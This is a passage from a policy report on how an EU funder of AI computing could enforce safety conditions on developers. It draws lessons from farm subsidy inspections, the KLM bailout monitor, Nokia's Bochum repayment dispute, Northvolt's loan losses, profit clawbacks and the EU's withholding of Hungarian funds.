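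A better rule would require the developer to have followed its framework last time. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to have outsiders test every model for hacking ability before release, and it released its latest model in March. EuroHPC could ask the testing organisation directly when it received the model. If it received the model in May, the developer broke its promise, and the official can establish this without judging AI risk. This is about as close as a safety rule can come to looking up a firm in an insolvency register. The rule depends on testers being willing to answer and independent enough to be believed, and it doesn't help with a developer that has never released a model. Such a developer could start with a small allocation and build up a record, as some applicants for British computing time already do.

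EuroHPC would also have to write any promise that influenced its decision into the terms for the computing hours. Otherwise, like the Commission with the wildlife crossings, it would have approved something because of a remedy it could not demand. The ESMC decision is a better model because the company accepted its duties as part of the approval.

A developer with a bad record might still get round such a rule by applying through a new subsidiary. The auditors found that EU rules give officials limited scope to exclude a recipient's affiliates or owners. EuroHPC could ask large users of its computing time for the ownership documents it already requires from the leaders of gigafactory bids, and check the record of the whole group.

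A developer could also run its risky project on commercial chips and use the subsidised hours for a harmless one, just as a government could buy the boilers from another budget. Assessing the developer's conduct across all its models would address this better than assessing only the subsidised project, but it would be more intrusive and hard to justify for applicants requesting only a few thousand hours.

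EuroHPC could not apply these rules to the whole public share of a gigafactory by itself, because national governments distribute the hours they buy. Those governments do not have to consult the EU's blacklist, so a developer that EuroHPC had excluded for falsifying test results could apply to a national ministry for time on the same machines. To prevent this, EuroHPC and the governments would need to agree to honour each other's exclusions before they allocate any hours.

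## Do audits and inspections find breaches?

Inspectors find many breaches of rules about things they can count, but very few when the offence leaves no trace by the time they arrive. EU farm subsidies, which have carried environmental, food-safety and animal-welfare conditions since 2005, provide the longest record of both. When the Dutch government rescued the airline KLM in 2020, it instead appointed one man to monitor the company. He found breaches and reported them publicly, but the government had little means of punishing them.

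### How farm inspections work

Under cross-compliance, a farmer who broke certain standards lost part of their subsidy. In 2015 it covered 7.5 million farmers and about €47 billion in payments, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Making cross-compliance more effective and achieving simplification remains challenging* (2016). Some standards, such as protecting soil from erosion, applied only to subsidy recipients. Many others were existing laws, such as those on pesticides and cattle registration, which bind every farmer, subsidised or not. The gigafactory tender's duty to comply with the AI Act likewise repeats existing law, but cross-compliance added inspections and a scale of subsidy cuts.

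National authorities had to inspect at least 1 per cent of recipients a year, or 3 per cent for some rules, such as those on identifying animals. In the 2015 financial year they inspected 2.31 per cent. If they had picked farms at random, a farmer could have expected one inspection every 43 years. They chose some farms by risk, so farms that looked risky may have been inspected more often.

A breach led to a cut in that year's payment. The cut was normally 3 per cent for negligence, though authorities could lower it or raise it to 5 per cent. It could be up to 15 per cent for a repeated breach. A deliberate breach led to a cut of at least 20 per cent and sometimes the loss of the whole payment.

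Farmers often knew that the inspector was coming. Under the EU's 2014 control rules, authorities could announce a visit up to 14 days ahead, or up to 48 hours ahead for checks on livestock payments, provided that the warning did not defeat the purpose of the check. Two weeks is enough time to replace missing ear tags or update a register, but not to build a manure store. Notice therefore weakens checks on records most, and a funder would mostly be checking records at an AI developer. If inspectors give two weeks' notice, they need logs that nobody can rewrite in that time.

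### What inspectors found and what they missed

National inspectors and the EU's auditors both found many breaches. The auditors tested their own random samples of payments from the EU's two farm funds.

| Financial year | Farms in breach, national inspections | Payments with a breach, main farm fund (auditors) | Payments with a breach, rural development fund (auditors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 21% | 14% | 36% |
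| 2012 | 20% | 16% | 33% |
| 2013 | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| 2014 | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| 2015 | 29% | – | – |

The national figures include farms that inspectors picked because they looked risky, so the figures probably overstate the breach rate for all farms. The auditors tested only some of the rules and changed which ones they tested. They did not test animal registration for the main fund in 2011 and 2012, so part of the rise from 14 to 27 per cent may come from testing more rules.

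Half of the breaches that national inspectors recorded concerned the keeping of animals, while the rules on wild birds and natural habitats had a breach rate below 1 per cent. That low rate more likely reflects weak checks than good compliance. *Is cross compliance an effective policy?* (2009), an earlier European Court of Auditors audit of seven countries, found that Finland, France, Greece and Slovenia had made 11,633 checks on the bird rules and 14,896 on the habitat rules without detecting a breach. French and Dutch inspectors did not visit the fields for these checks, even in protected areas. In Slovenia, inspectors checked most farmers only for criminal convictions for certain offences.

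Other inspectors found breaches that the cross-compliance checks missed. In 2006 Finnish milk-hygiene inspectors found faults on 48 per cent of the farms they visited, while Finland reported a rate of 6 per cent from its cross-compliance sample. The Dutch cross-compliance sample contained no breaches of the environmental directives that year, but separate checks found 101 breaches of the nitrate rules alone. The Dutch authorities could not explain the difference.

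Inspectors missed some breaches because they usually visited a farm once, in summer, while farmers plough and spread manure in other seasons. Safety evaluations have the same weakness if a developer runs them only once. A model that passes in the fourth week of a twelve-week training run may acquire hacking skills in the tenth, so a funder has to tie the checks to stages of training.

Vague rules made breaches harder to find. Inspectors had to decide whether farmers met requirements such as "food stuffs must be safe" without a definition or instructions on what counted as a breach. They did much better at checking ear tags, because they only had to see whether an animal had one.

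Some of the reported compliance also came from farms to which the rule did not apply. Greece told the Commission that 4,784 farms had passed checks on the use of sewage sludge, but none of those farms used any. Its inspection form had no box for "does not apply", so inspectors recorded the farms as compliant. A funder that asked every user of a supercomputer to confirm compliance with a rule on dangerous biological models could inflate its compliance figure in the same way, by counting climate scientists whose work the rule does not cover.

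Lawmakers dropped or weakened some rules that inspectors could not check. From 2014 they narrowed the bird and habitat rules because an inspector could prove a breach only by catching the farmer in the act. They also removed the duties to report certain animal diseases from cross-compliance, reasoning that routine checks do not suit exceptional events. This is a discouraging precedent for attaching incident reporting to subsidised computing time. An inspector who asks a developer for its incident reports will see only the ones it wrote. To find unreported incidents, the inspector would need evidence from someone else, such as the operator's network logs or records from a company that the developer's model had attacked.

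### What a breach costs the farmer

A farmer who thought only about money would compare the saving from a breach with the expected penalty. That penalty is the chance of an inspection, times the chance that the inspector notices the breach, times the cut. The average payment in 2015 was €47 billion ÷ 7.5 million, or about €6,300. Suppose that the inspector notices half the time and the authority applies the normal 3 per cent cut:

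0.0231 × 0.5 × 0.03 × €6,300 ≈ €2.20 a year

The 50 per cent is an assumption, but a perfect inspector would only double the result.

Actual cuts were often larger, because some farms receive far more than the average and some breaches were repeated or deliberate. Authorities imposed €67.5 million in penalties for 2014. If they inspected 2.31 per cent of the 7.5 million farmers and found 29 per cent of those in breach, about 50,000 farmers were penalised, at an average of roughly €1,300 each. Multiplying that average by the chance of inspection gives an expected penalty of about €31 a year for a farmer in breach.

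The auditors cited a Dutch dairy farmer who estimated that a manure store of the required size would cost €20,000 to €30,000. The average payment cut in the Netherlands was €100. If a €20,000 store lasts 20 years, it costs €1,000 a year. With a 2.31 per cent chance of inspection and a 50 per cent chance that an inspection finds the breach, the cut would have to be about €87,000 to outweigh the saving from not building the store. That is nearly 14 times the average farm's annual payment.

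Yet about three-quarters of the farmers inspected between 2011 and 2014 had broken none of the rules checked, so the expected penalty cannot be the only reason farmers comply. Many of the rules cost little to follow, national law also imposes fines, and plenty of farmers presumably want to farm properly. The payment cuts seem to have done little to change offenders' behaviour. In Finland, more than half of the 104 farms penalised in 2005 were penalised again in 2006.

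Unlike a farm ministry, a funder of AI computing would have only a handful of large recipients and could inspect every one. Suppose the hypothetical developer with free hours worth €120 million would save €3 million by skipping an outside evaluation. If the funder always inspects and catches the omission 30 per cent of the time, a penalty of €10 million, about 8 per cent of the subsidy, cancels the expected gain. At the farm inspection rate, the penalty would have to be €433 million, more than three times the subsidy. Once the funder inspects everyone, the weak point is the 30 per cent detection rate, which depends mainly on whether the inspector understands what the developer shows them.

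Farmers also found it hard to predict the penalty for a breach, because authorities disagreed. The auditors asked 64 paying agencies, the bodies that pay out the subsidies, how they would treat a farmer with about 75 cattle who had registered 20 of them late. Ten would have made no cut to the subsidy, 13 would have cut it by 1 per cent, 29 by 3 per cent and 10 by 5 per cent, while two did not answer. National governments will distribute much of the public time in the gigafactories, and if each sets its own penalties, developers will face the same uncertainty.

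### The 2023 reform

In 2023 the EU replaced cross-compliance with conditionality, which absorbed environmental practices that had previously earned farmers a separate payment. The normal payment cut for an unintentional breach stayed at 3 per cent. In 2024, after farmers protested, the EU exempted farms of up to 10 hectares from conditionality inspections and penalties. Most recipients have farms that small, but they farm only about a tenth of the land.

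The reform also added a condition on labour law, which member states had to apply by 2025. It covers written terms of employment and safety at work. Labour inspectors, rather than farm inspectors, enforce the law as they did before and pass their final decisions to the paying agency, which then cuts the subsidy.

This arrangement means crop inspectors don't have to judge employment contracts, but it cannot uncover breaches that labour inspectors have missed. EuroHPC could copy it by agreeing to reduce a developer's computing hours whenever the Commission fines that developer under the AI Act. EuroHPC would then need hardly any inspectors of its own, but it would learn nothing about models that fall outside the Act.

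### The state agent at KLM

In 2020 the Dutch government offered KLM €3.4 billion, the biggest support package of any Dutch company according to DutchNews.nl's *KLM criticised for not meeting coronavirus bail-out terms* (2023). The state lent up to €1 billion and guaranteed 90 per cent of a €2.4 billion credit line from banks. In return, KLM had to produce a plan by 1 October 2020 to cut the costs it could control by at least 15 per cent, according to the Dutch government (2020). Other conditions covered staff pay, dividends, profit-sharing, night flights and carbon emissions. KLM also had to stop facilitating possible tax avoidance by staff who lived abroad.

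The Dutch government appointed Jeroen Kremers as "state agent" to monitor the conditions. *Brief van de ministers van Financiën en Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2021), a government letter to parliament, sets out his powers, which went far beyond those of a farm inspector. He could attend meetings of KLM's supervisory board, add items to its agenda and see information its members received. KLM also sent him quarterly reports. Unlike a board member, he had no duty to act in the company's interest, so he could concentrate on the conditions.

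For the first year and a half he had mostly good news, and ministers later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the model had worked well in that period. Compliance worsened from mid-2022, when inflation was high and staff were scarce. The Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Financiën en van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023) summarises his fifth and last report:

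- KLM had beaten the 15 per cent target in 2021 and 2022, but with savings that would not last. Kremers put the shortfall at €250 million in 2023, rising to €475 million a year from 2025.
- Pilots and better-paid staff had given up much less pay than KLM had promised. Lower-paid staff had broadly done their part.
- KLM had announced a profit-sharing payment for 2022 although the agreement forbade it.
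- KLM had proposed charging staff who lived abroad €125 a month for their flights to work. Kremers thought the charge should be at least four times as high, and the pilots rejected it anyway.
- KLM had respected the dividend ban and the conditions on noise and the local environment.

He had more trouble with the aviation conditions. Some only required KLM to make an effort, and others set targets for 2030, four years after the package was due to end. The ministry drew up a monitoring plan with him and KLM to turn the conditions into things he could check. In May 2023 KLM submitted only part of the information he needed, so he could not assess all the conditions.

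Ministers said they were disappointed and pressed KLM's management, with little result. They could not recall the loan or withdraw the guarantee over a breach, because the banks had not wanted to lend to a weak airline if the state could pull out on its own. KLM repaid its loans in 2022 and ended the package in April 2023, and the conditions lapsed with it. Based on advice from two outside lawyers, the finance minister told parliament in October that legal action had no realistic chance of success (the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de minister van Financiën* (2023)).

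The case was weak partly because Kremers and the lawyers applied different rules. Kremers judged KLM by whether its savings would last, which was the purpose of the condition. But the written agreement did not require lasting savings, as the finance minister conceded to a member of parliament in Van der Lee and Kaag's *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee (GroenLinks)* (2023). KLM's restructuring plan, which set out how it would save the money, was not legally part of the agreement either. A monitor who reported that a developer's evaluations were "not rigorous enough" would be in the same position if the contract only required the developer to carry out evaluations.

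Kremers disagreed with the ministers about how helpless they had been. In May he wrote to them, as state agent for KLM, that a government is not credible if it has only powers it cannot use (Staatsagent voor KLM, 2023). He pointed out that the International Monetary Fund will stop a loan programme even if private lenders then withdraw too. He would have preferred to pay the aid in stages as KLM met its conditions, though he accepted that the crisis had left little time for that. In October he complained that the ministry had sent parliament the letter ruling out legal action without letting him comment on it first (Staatsagent voor KLM, 2023). He later disputed that the two legal advisers were independent enough to review the case (Kremers).

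The consultancy EY reviewed the rescue for the government in *Evaluatie Steunpakket KLM* (2024). According to the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Financiën en van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2024), EY thought that the agent's rights to information were adequate on paper. But he had to hire outside advisers, partly because he had come to doubt the accuracy of what KLM told him. Relations soured and sometimes became personal, and he felt pressured by KLM. EY recommended giving the job to an organisation instead of one person. It also recommended financial consequences for breaches while the support was still running, since the government had considered enforcement only after the package ended.

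### Ethics checks on EU research grants

The ethics review in Horizon Europe is meant to catch problems before the work starts. Applicants fill in an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI. The Commission or one of its agencies then screens the proposals, with the help of outside ethics experts, and sends the difficult ones for a fuller assessment. The experts can clear a project, ask for changes, or advise against funding it. They often attach requirements, which become duties under the grant agreement. For example, a project may need approval from a hospital's ethics committee before any patient takes part. The Commission can also check on a running project and stop one that is ethically unacceptable.

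This is the closest existing EU procedure to a safety review of AI projects, and EuroHPC could adapt much of it. The experts know the subject better than a general grant officer, and they can change a project while that is still easy. However, they work mainly from documents that the researchers wrote. If a team describes its model as a tool for finding software bugs but doesn't mention that it also writes code to exploit them, the reviewers may never find out. For sensitive projects the experts can also require an independent ethics adviser, but the project usually chooses the adviser and so could pick a lenient one, as could an AI developer that chooses its own outside evaluator.

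### When recipients check themselves

The EU's recovery fund relied much more on the recipient governments. The Commission checked the evidence for each milestone or target before it paid, but governments were responsible for ensuring that the spending followed EU and national law, including public procurement and State aid rules. They sent the Commission a signed declaration and a summary of their own audits with each payment request.

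In a 2023 report on these controls, the EU's auditors concluded that this left an "assurance gap" at EU level. The Commission could say that a government had renovated the promised number of schools, but it had much less verified information on whether officials had awarded the building contracts lawfully. Its planned audits of national control systems would only partly fill the gap. The people checking the contracts worked for the government that would lose money if they found a problem.

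The gigafactory tender risks a similar gap. EuroHPC's technical audits cover only the machines, which is like counting the renovated schools. If EuroHPC later added a duty to isolate dangerous experiments and accepted the operator's own statement that it was doing so, it would still know very little about the experiments.

### Inspecting an AI developer

The four monitors differ in who they answer to, what they can see and what they know.

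| Monitor | Answers to | Access | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm inspector | National authorities | The farm, usually for one visit | Good on animals and records, weak on wildlife |
| KLM's state agent | The ministries that arranged the rescue | Board meetings and papers throughout | Needed outside advisers |
| Ethics expert | The Commission or its agencies | Mostly the applicant's documents | Specialist |
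| National authority in the recovery fund | The government receiving the money | Extensive | Knows national systems well |

Kremers was the most independent of the recipient, but he doubted he was independent enough of the government. He worked as a contractor for the ministry, with staff on loan from the departments whose policies he was monitoring, and others held most of the power to punish. EuroHPC would face a comparable conflict of interest if its own officials inspected developers. They need the gigafactories to attract customers and produce successful European models, so a finding that halts a flagship project would embarrass them as well as the developer. An outside inspectorate with a fixed budget from the funder would have less reason to be lenient. It should also have the right to publish its findings, since publicity was about the only pressure Kremers could apply.

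His access at KLM is a good starting point for AI inspections. An inspector could sit in on the developer's safety committee and see the same test results as its managers. But KLM's board papers were only as reliable as the people who wrote them, and a developer can run a weak test in good faith. The inspector therefore also needs to test the model at several points in training and get the job records from the operator. An operator has less reason than the developer to hide a skipped evaluation, though it will not want to lose a large customer.

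Few people could do all of this, and the farm record suggests splitting the work. Ordinary auditors can check whether a test took place before a deadline, whether the developer used the hours for the approved project and whether anyone altered the logs. Specialists would then have time to judge whether the test was good enough to reveal a dangerous ability, which auditors can't do. Farm inspectors produced many findings about missing paperwork and almost none about wild birds, and EuroHPC would probably see a similar pattern if it hired only auditors.

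## Is the money recovered when conditions are broken?

Governments seldom recover much of the money they have already paid out. Withholding money they have not yet paid works better, because the recipient has to act to get it. In KLM's case, the Dutch government looked into legal action only after the support had ended, when it had nothing left to withhold.

A public funder can get its money back, or keep it, in four ways.

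| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment after a broken promise | The recipient fails to do something it agreed to do | The body that paid, or a court if the recipient refuses | Months or years after the body notices |
| Profit sharing | The project earns more than the recipient forecast | The government, using a formula fixed at the start | Until the forecast period ends |
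| Recovery of unlawful aid | A government paid aid without the European Commission's approval | The Commission gives the order and the government collects | Normally four months on paper, sometimes many years |
| Withholding | The recipient misses a requirement before a payment | The body that pays | No time, because the money has not left |

### Nokia's factory in Bochum

In January 2008 Nokia announced that it would close its profitable plant in Bochum, in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, cutting at least 2,300 jobs. The state had subsidised the plant in 1998 and 1999, and according to DW's *Phone Bill Due*, Nokia had agreed in return to employ 2,860 full staff members with benefits. The state now claimed that the company had fallen 200 to 400 jobs short of that number between 2002 and 2005.

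The state first asked for the original €41 million, but Nokia refused to pay, according to DW's *Subsidy Fraud?* (2008). On 11 March the state issued a formal notice for about €60 million, according to Stettes's *Social plan for redundant workers agreed at Nokia plant in Bochum* (2008). Nine years of interest at a little over 4 per cent would explain the increase. Nokia let the deadline pass, and its spokesperson said it had not paid and did not intend to. The state threatened to sue, according to Evertiq's *Nokia refuses to pay back subsidies*.

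The claim depended on how many jobs had existed several years earlier and which jobs counted, not on the closure itself. A condition about "full staff members with benefits" appears to exclude agency workers, so a factory could have a full production line and still be in breach. A duty on an AI developer to keep 20 safety researchers would lead to the same argument about contractors and part-timers unless the contract specified whether they counted.

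The two sides settled in July, so no court decided the question. Nokia agreed to pay €20 million, plus the proceeds from selling the plant, into a programme called Growth for Bochum. The state's bank added another €20 million, and Nokia, the bank and the city were to run the programme jointly, according to BetaNews' *After dumping German plant, Nokia to pitch in on 'Growth for Bochum'* (2008). DW's *Phone Row* (2008) reports that Nokia also repaid a separate €1.3 million plus interest, and describes €4 million in federal research grants.

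Excluding the sale proceeds, the €20 million was a third of what the state had demanded, and it went to local development instead of the state budget. But the demand was severe. A shortfall of 200 to 400 posts is 7 to 14 per cent of 2,860, so a proportional repayment would have been roughly €4 million to €8 million, including interest, which is less than Nokia paid. The state might have recovered a smaller sum with less trouble if the contract had set a repayment for each missing job.

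Earlier checks would also have helped. North Rhine-Westphalia made its first demand more than two years after the alleged shortfall ended, once Nokia had announced that it was leaving. In IISD's *Nokia and North Rhine-Westphalia spar over investment subsidies*, Kenneth Thomas, an academic who studies investment subsidies, says that companies often fail to provide all the promised jobs and that governments very often do not monitor them closely.

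### Northvolt's German project

Nokia could easily have paid, but Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, could not. It planned a factory at Heide in the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein, and in October 2023 KfW, the public development bank, bought a €600 million convertible bond (a loan that the lender can exchange for shares) from it. The federal government and the state each carried half the risk. KfW strictly required Northvolt to pass all the money to its German project company as equity, according to the Bundestag's *Northvolt-Wandelanleihe* (2026), which prints the government's answers to questions from the AfD party.

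Northvolt sought bankruptcy protection in the United States in November 2024 and went bankrupt in Sweden the following March. Bloomberg's *Germany Takes On €600 Million in Northvolt Debt After Insolvency* (2024) reported that the German federal government had promised to reimburse KfW, a public bank, for more than €600 million, including related costs. This moved the loss from the bank to the public budget.

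Some of the money was recovered. The project company still had €222 million unspent. It used a German restructuring law to settle with its creditors and stay out of the parent's insolvency. By April 2026 it had repaid €153 million and was due to pay the other €69 million by the summer, according to Noerr (2026), the law firm that advised it. The two payments make up 37 per cent of the bond, which leaves a public loss of about €378 million before interest and costs. osna.fm's *Northvolt Crisis* cites a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt of possible further liabilities dating from 2020.

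The €222 million came back because the project company had not spent it, and probably also because KfW had required it to be kept in a separate company, out of reach of most of the parent's creditors. Nobody had to prove a breach. If KfW had paid in stages as construction advanced, it would have held the unspent money all along.

The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, criticised how the economy ministry made the decision. According to press reports quoted in the AfD's questions, the auditors found that the ministry had not properly identified and assessed important risks, and had relied largely on "the principle of hope". According to the same reports, a single unit in the ministry did most of the risk assessment and the finance ministry did none of its own.

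The ministry had relied on the accounting firm PwC, which ran 20,000 simulations of how Northvolt's value might develop. In 14 per cent of them, the company could not repay in full. But PwC started from Northvolt's own business plan, which assumed that the company would become one of the world's ten largest battery suppliers within three or four years. PwC also used listed companies to estimate how much Northvolt's value might vary, and according to the press reports, the auditors objected that these companies were much more mature than Northvolt. The final version of PwC's report is dated 6 November 2023, a week after KfW signed. KfW had signed on condition that the federal government would cover its losses, and the government could still have refused, because it did not formally agree until 12 December.

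The government replied that more than 30 private investors had invested on the same terms, and that the crisis came from outside events nobody could foresee, such as trouble at a major customer. It still promised to have more than one body check such risks in future. Schleswig-Holstein's auditors published a report in May 2026. According to *Northvolt* (2026), a press release from the SSW, an opposition party in the state, the auditors found that missing information had made it almost impossible to estimate whether the public would have to pay.

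A repayment clause therefore lets the funder recover at most what the recipient's assets are worth when the funder uses it. The funder would probably recover even less from an AI start-up than from a battery factory, because the start-up's main assets may be its staff, who can leave, and a model that loses value as better ones appear.

### Sharing unexpected profits

Profit sharing deals with the opposite case, where the company does better than the forecast it gave the government. The EU has used this kind of clawback in Important Projects of Common European Interest (IPCEIs), cross-border projects in fields such as batteries and chips that several member states subsidise together. Before approving the aid, officials estimate the funding gap, the amount by which the project's expected income falls short of its cost. If the project later earns more than forecast, the member state receives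 a share of the surplus.

RVO (2022), the Dutch enterprise agency, sets out how to calculate it. For each year, officials subtract the forecast cash flow from the actual one. They then carry each difference forward to the final year at the company's average cost of capital (WACC), the return that its lenders and shareholders expect, and add up the results:

surplus = sum over all years of (actual − forecast) × (1 + WACC)^(years until the end date)

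A hypothetical plant costs €100 million to build, and the company expects it to earn €30 million a year for three years. At a cost of capital of 10 per cent, those earnings are worth €74.6 million at the start, so the government pays the funding gap of €25.4 million as aid. The plant then has a poor first year and two good ones.

| Year | Forecast (€m) | Actual (€m) | Difference (€m) | Multiplier | Value in year 3 (€m) |
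|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | −5 | 1.21 | −6.05 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | +10 | 1.10 | +11.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | +15 | 1.00 | +15.00 |
| Total | | | | | 19.95 |

If the government's share is half, it receives about €10 million at the end of the third year. With perfect foresight it would have paid only €10.4 million in aid, so it overpaid by €15 million at the start. The €10 million is worth €7.5 million when discounted to the start, so the government recovers half of its overpayment. The company keeps the other half, so the clawback reduces the reward for deliberately pessimistic forecasts but does not remove it.

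Real forecasts are less certain, because a plant usually operates for longer than its business plan covers. Business Finland's *IPCEI guidance on funding gap and reporting* gives a formula for the plant's value after the last planned year: that year's cash flow, increased by one year's growth and divided by the cost of capital minus the growth rate. If the cash flow in the last planned year is €30 million and the cost of capital is 10 per cent, the plant's value after that year is €300 million with no growth, or about €383 million with growth of 2 per cent a year. An official who accepts a low growth rate may pay far more aid than the project needs.

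It is unclear whether any member state has yet received money under an IPCEI clawback. RVO sets the end date at the last year covered by the funding gap calculation and extends it if the project runs late, so many payments would not be due yet. A project that fails never owes a clawback payment. A government may also give up its claim before the profits arrive, as the US government did when it renegotiated Intel's grant.

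None of this penalises misconduct. A developer that skipped its safety tests would share its profits on the same terms as a careful developer if its model sold well, and would owe nothing if the model sold badly.

### Recovering unlawful aid

State aid law has a separate procedure for recovering aid that a government should not have paid. The Commission investigates aid given without its approval. If it finds that the aid distorts the single market, it orders the government to recover the money with interest. The aim is to restore competition, so a company may have to repay aid even if it met every condition. The government usually has four months to collect it under national procedures. EU Reporter's *State aid* (2019) describes the notice, revised that year, in which the Commission explains these rules to national authorities.

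Recovery can take much longer than four months. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in tax advantages from Apple. Ireland and Apple both challenged the order. Apple paid the money into escrow in 2018, but Ireland could not keep it until the Court of Justice upheld the order in September 2024.

Bulgaria was even less successful. In 2014 the Commission ordered it to recover aid given by swapping state forest for private land on terms that favoured the private owners. A year later, leaving aside transactions too small to count as aid, Bulgaria had not effectively recovered any of it, according to the judgment quoted in Lexxion's *Judicial Challenges to Recovery of Incompatible State Aid*. The Court rejected Bulgaria's argument that domestic lawsuits had made recovery impossible and ordered the country to pay the costs of the case, as Ganado Advocates' *Bulgaria’s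 Forest-Land Swaps* explains. National courts can also order recovery, for example when a competitor sues, but they rarely did between 2007 and 2017.

The procedure could still be useful for AI conditions because it also covers misused aid, meaning aid used in breach of the Commission's approval. If the Commission approved national support for a training project on condition that the developer let outsiders test the model, and the developer then refused, the Commission could order the government to recover the support. The government could not waive the debt, although Bulgaria's example suggests that it could be slow to collect. The procedure would not cover EuroHPC's own computing hours, which fall outside State aid law.

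### Withheld payments to Hungary

The EU has had more success withholding money than recovering it. In December 2022 the Council suspended 55 per cent of the money for three Hungarian regional development programmes, worth about €6.3 billion, because of corruption risks. Daily News Hungary's *The clock is ticking* (2025) describes the mechanism. The Commission had also blocked other regional funds until Hungary made its courts more independent, and it made money from the recovery fund conditional on a long list of reforms.

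The first large concession came a year later. Hungary changed how the Curia, its supreme court, assigns cases, so that nobody could influence which judge got which case. After this and other court reforms, the Commission unblocked €10.2 billion of regional funds, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). The decision came just before a summit at which EU leaders needed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine, so it is hard to tell how much the reforms influenced it.

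Hungary did not do enough to free the €6.3 billion, part of which had an expiry date. At the end of 2024 it permanently lost €1.04 billion, the first time the EU had enforced such a loss, according to an AFP report in Fortune's *Billion-euro blow for Hungary’s Orban as frozen EU funds are lost* (2025). It was set to lose over €1 billion more at the end of 2025. A recipient has little reason to comply if it expects the funder to give in. In December 2025 the economy minister, Márton Nagy, was still saying that the EU would eventually release everything, while another minister, Tibor Navracsics, admitted that the money would be lost, according to Telex's *Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion* (2026).

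Péter Magyar won Hungary's April 2026 election, and within weeks his government agreed a deal on €16.4 billion of EU money. Of this, €10 billion was from the recovery fund and depended on meeting 27 "super-milestones". These include joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, strengthening the country's anti-corruption authority and rewriting procurement rules (Zsiros, *Hungary unlocks €16.4bn in EU funds after Magyar secures deal with Brussels*, 2026). By October the government had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), and the Council ended the 2022 suspension. It released €4.2 billion, roughly what remained of the original €6.3 billion after the two losses.

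The EU therefore kept about €2.1 billion from Hungary without suing for its return. It is less clear whether this changed the Hungarian government's behaviour. Orbán's government carried out some court reforms, then accepted the losses instead of doing the rest. Most of the anti-corruption reforms came from Magyar's new government, which already wanted them. The money did give Magyar a strong reason to hurry, because the Commission cannot make any payment from the recovery fund after 31 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

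Withholding also hurt people who had no part in the breach. The EU restricted Hungarian universities' participation in the Erasmus+ exchange programme and Horizon Europe until the October decision. If a funder suspended a developer's computing hours over a safety breach, a hospital or university working on the same project would lose them too.

### How the recovery fund sets its cuts

The recovery fund can penalise small failures without withholding the whole payment. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones and targets for its €10 billion. It judged the remaining one, an interim report on how well certain tax rules work, only partly done. If the final assessment agrees, the Commission will reduce the payment in proportion, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). If all milestones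 counted equally, the cut would be about €79 million, but the Commission weighs them by importance, and sources told Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) that they expected the penalty to be "minimal".

Milestones on audit and control work differently, because a government that misses one can lose all future payments until it fixes the problem. The European Commission (2026) told the EU's auditors that it can also impose flat-rate corrections of up to 100 per cent, including on money it has already paid. A compute funder could copy this structure. For example, it might cut a developer's next block of hours by 5 per cent for a late incident report, and stop all hours if the developer refused access to evaluators, since the funder cannot check any other duty without that access.

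The European Court of Auditors' *Tackling fraud in the RRF* (2026) notes that when national authorities recover money from a contractor that committed fraud on a recovery-fund project, they do not have to return it to the EU budget. EuroHPC could have a similar problem if it paid an operator for a secure facility and the operator recovered damages from a customer that broke the rules.

A funder also has nothing left to withhold after the last payment. Hungary will receive almost all of its recovery money at once, and if a later government reversed the reforms, the Commission would have to try to get the money back. The commentator Pocze told DW that the Commission was "taking a risk" by trusting Magyar to keep his promises. An AI funder would take the same risk if it released all its computing hours before a model's final safety tests.

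### Will governments punish a company they chose to support?

Governments often won't recover the money, especially when doing so would destroy the company. Ministers who picked the company would have to explain its collapse, and the workers would lose their jobs. Banks would also become more cautious about lending to subsidised companies, as they already were with KLM.

But fear of bankruptcy does not explain every weak result. Nokia made a profit of €7.2 billion in 2007, so repaying €60 million would have cost it less than 1 per cent of that. It was already leaving Bochum, so the state had no jobs left to protect at the plant. North Rhine-Westphalia probably settled because it was unsure of winning in court and wanted Nokia's help in finding new employers. The German government did let Northvolt fail after supporting it, but by then most of the money was gone.

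The objection is strongest against full repayment, because a threat to take back €600 million from a company without cash is not believable. Small cuts to the next payment are easier to carry out. Under the quarterly payments planned for gigafactories, a Lot 1 operator would claim about €10 million each time, so a 10 per cent deduction for failing an audit of its security logs would be €1 million. Lenders who relied on the public purchases when financing the site could probably accept that, but they would resist a clause that let EuroHPC stop paying altogether.

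A funder can also leave the decision to someone else. Under state aid law, the Commission orders recovery, and the order stands even if repayment would make the company insolvent. An AI computing contract could automatically reduce the next payment when an outside inspectorate finds a breach, unless the funder publishes its reasons for overriding the finding. Officials could still protect a favoured company, but they would have to do so publicly.

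Small deductions have the same weakness as the farm subsidy cuts, because breaking the rule can still be profitable. For example, a developer that skipped a month of outside testing might release a model four weeks earlier and earn an extra €20 million. If its next block of hours were worth €30 million, a 10 per cent cut would cost it €3 million and leave it €17 million ahead. The funder would have to withhold at least two-thirds of the block to cancel the gain.

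## Do conditions change what firms do?

A subsidy condition achieves nothing if firms would have behaved the same way without it, even if the funder detects every breach and withholds payment each time. European energy schemes are a good place to look for an effect. Governments cut firms' taxes or paid part of their electricity costs, and in return asked for audits, management systems and targets much like the safety practices a funder might ask of an AI developer. Energy use is also metered, so researchers can compare firms inside a scheme with similar firms outside it.

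### Britain's discount for energy targets

In April 2001 Britain introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use that added about 15 per cent to a typical firm's energy bill. Firms in certain industries could sign a Climate Change Agreement, which cut the levy by 80 per cent if they accepted a target for energy use or carbon emissions. With an agreement, a plant with an energy bill of £1 million before tax would pay about £30,000 in levy instead of £150,000. The discounts cost the government an estimated £366 million in 2003.

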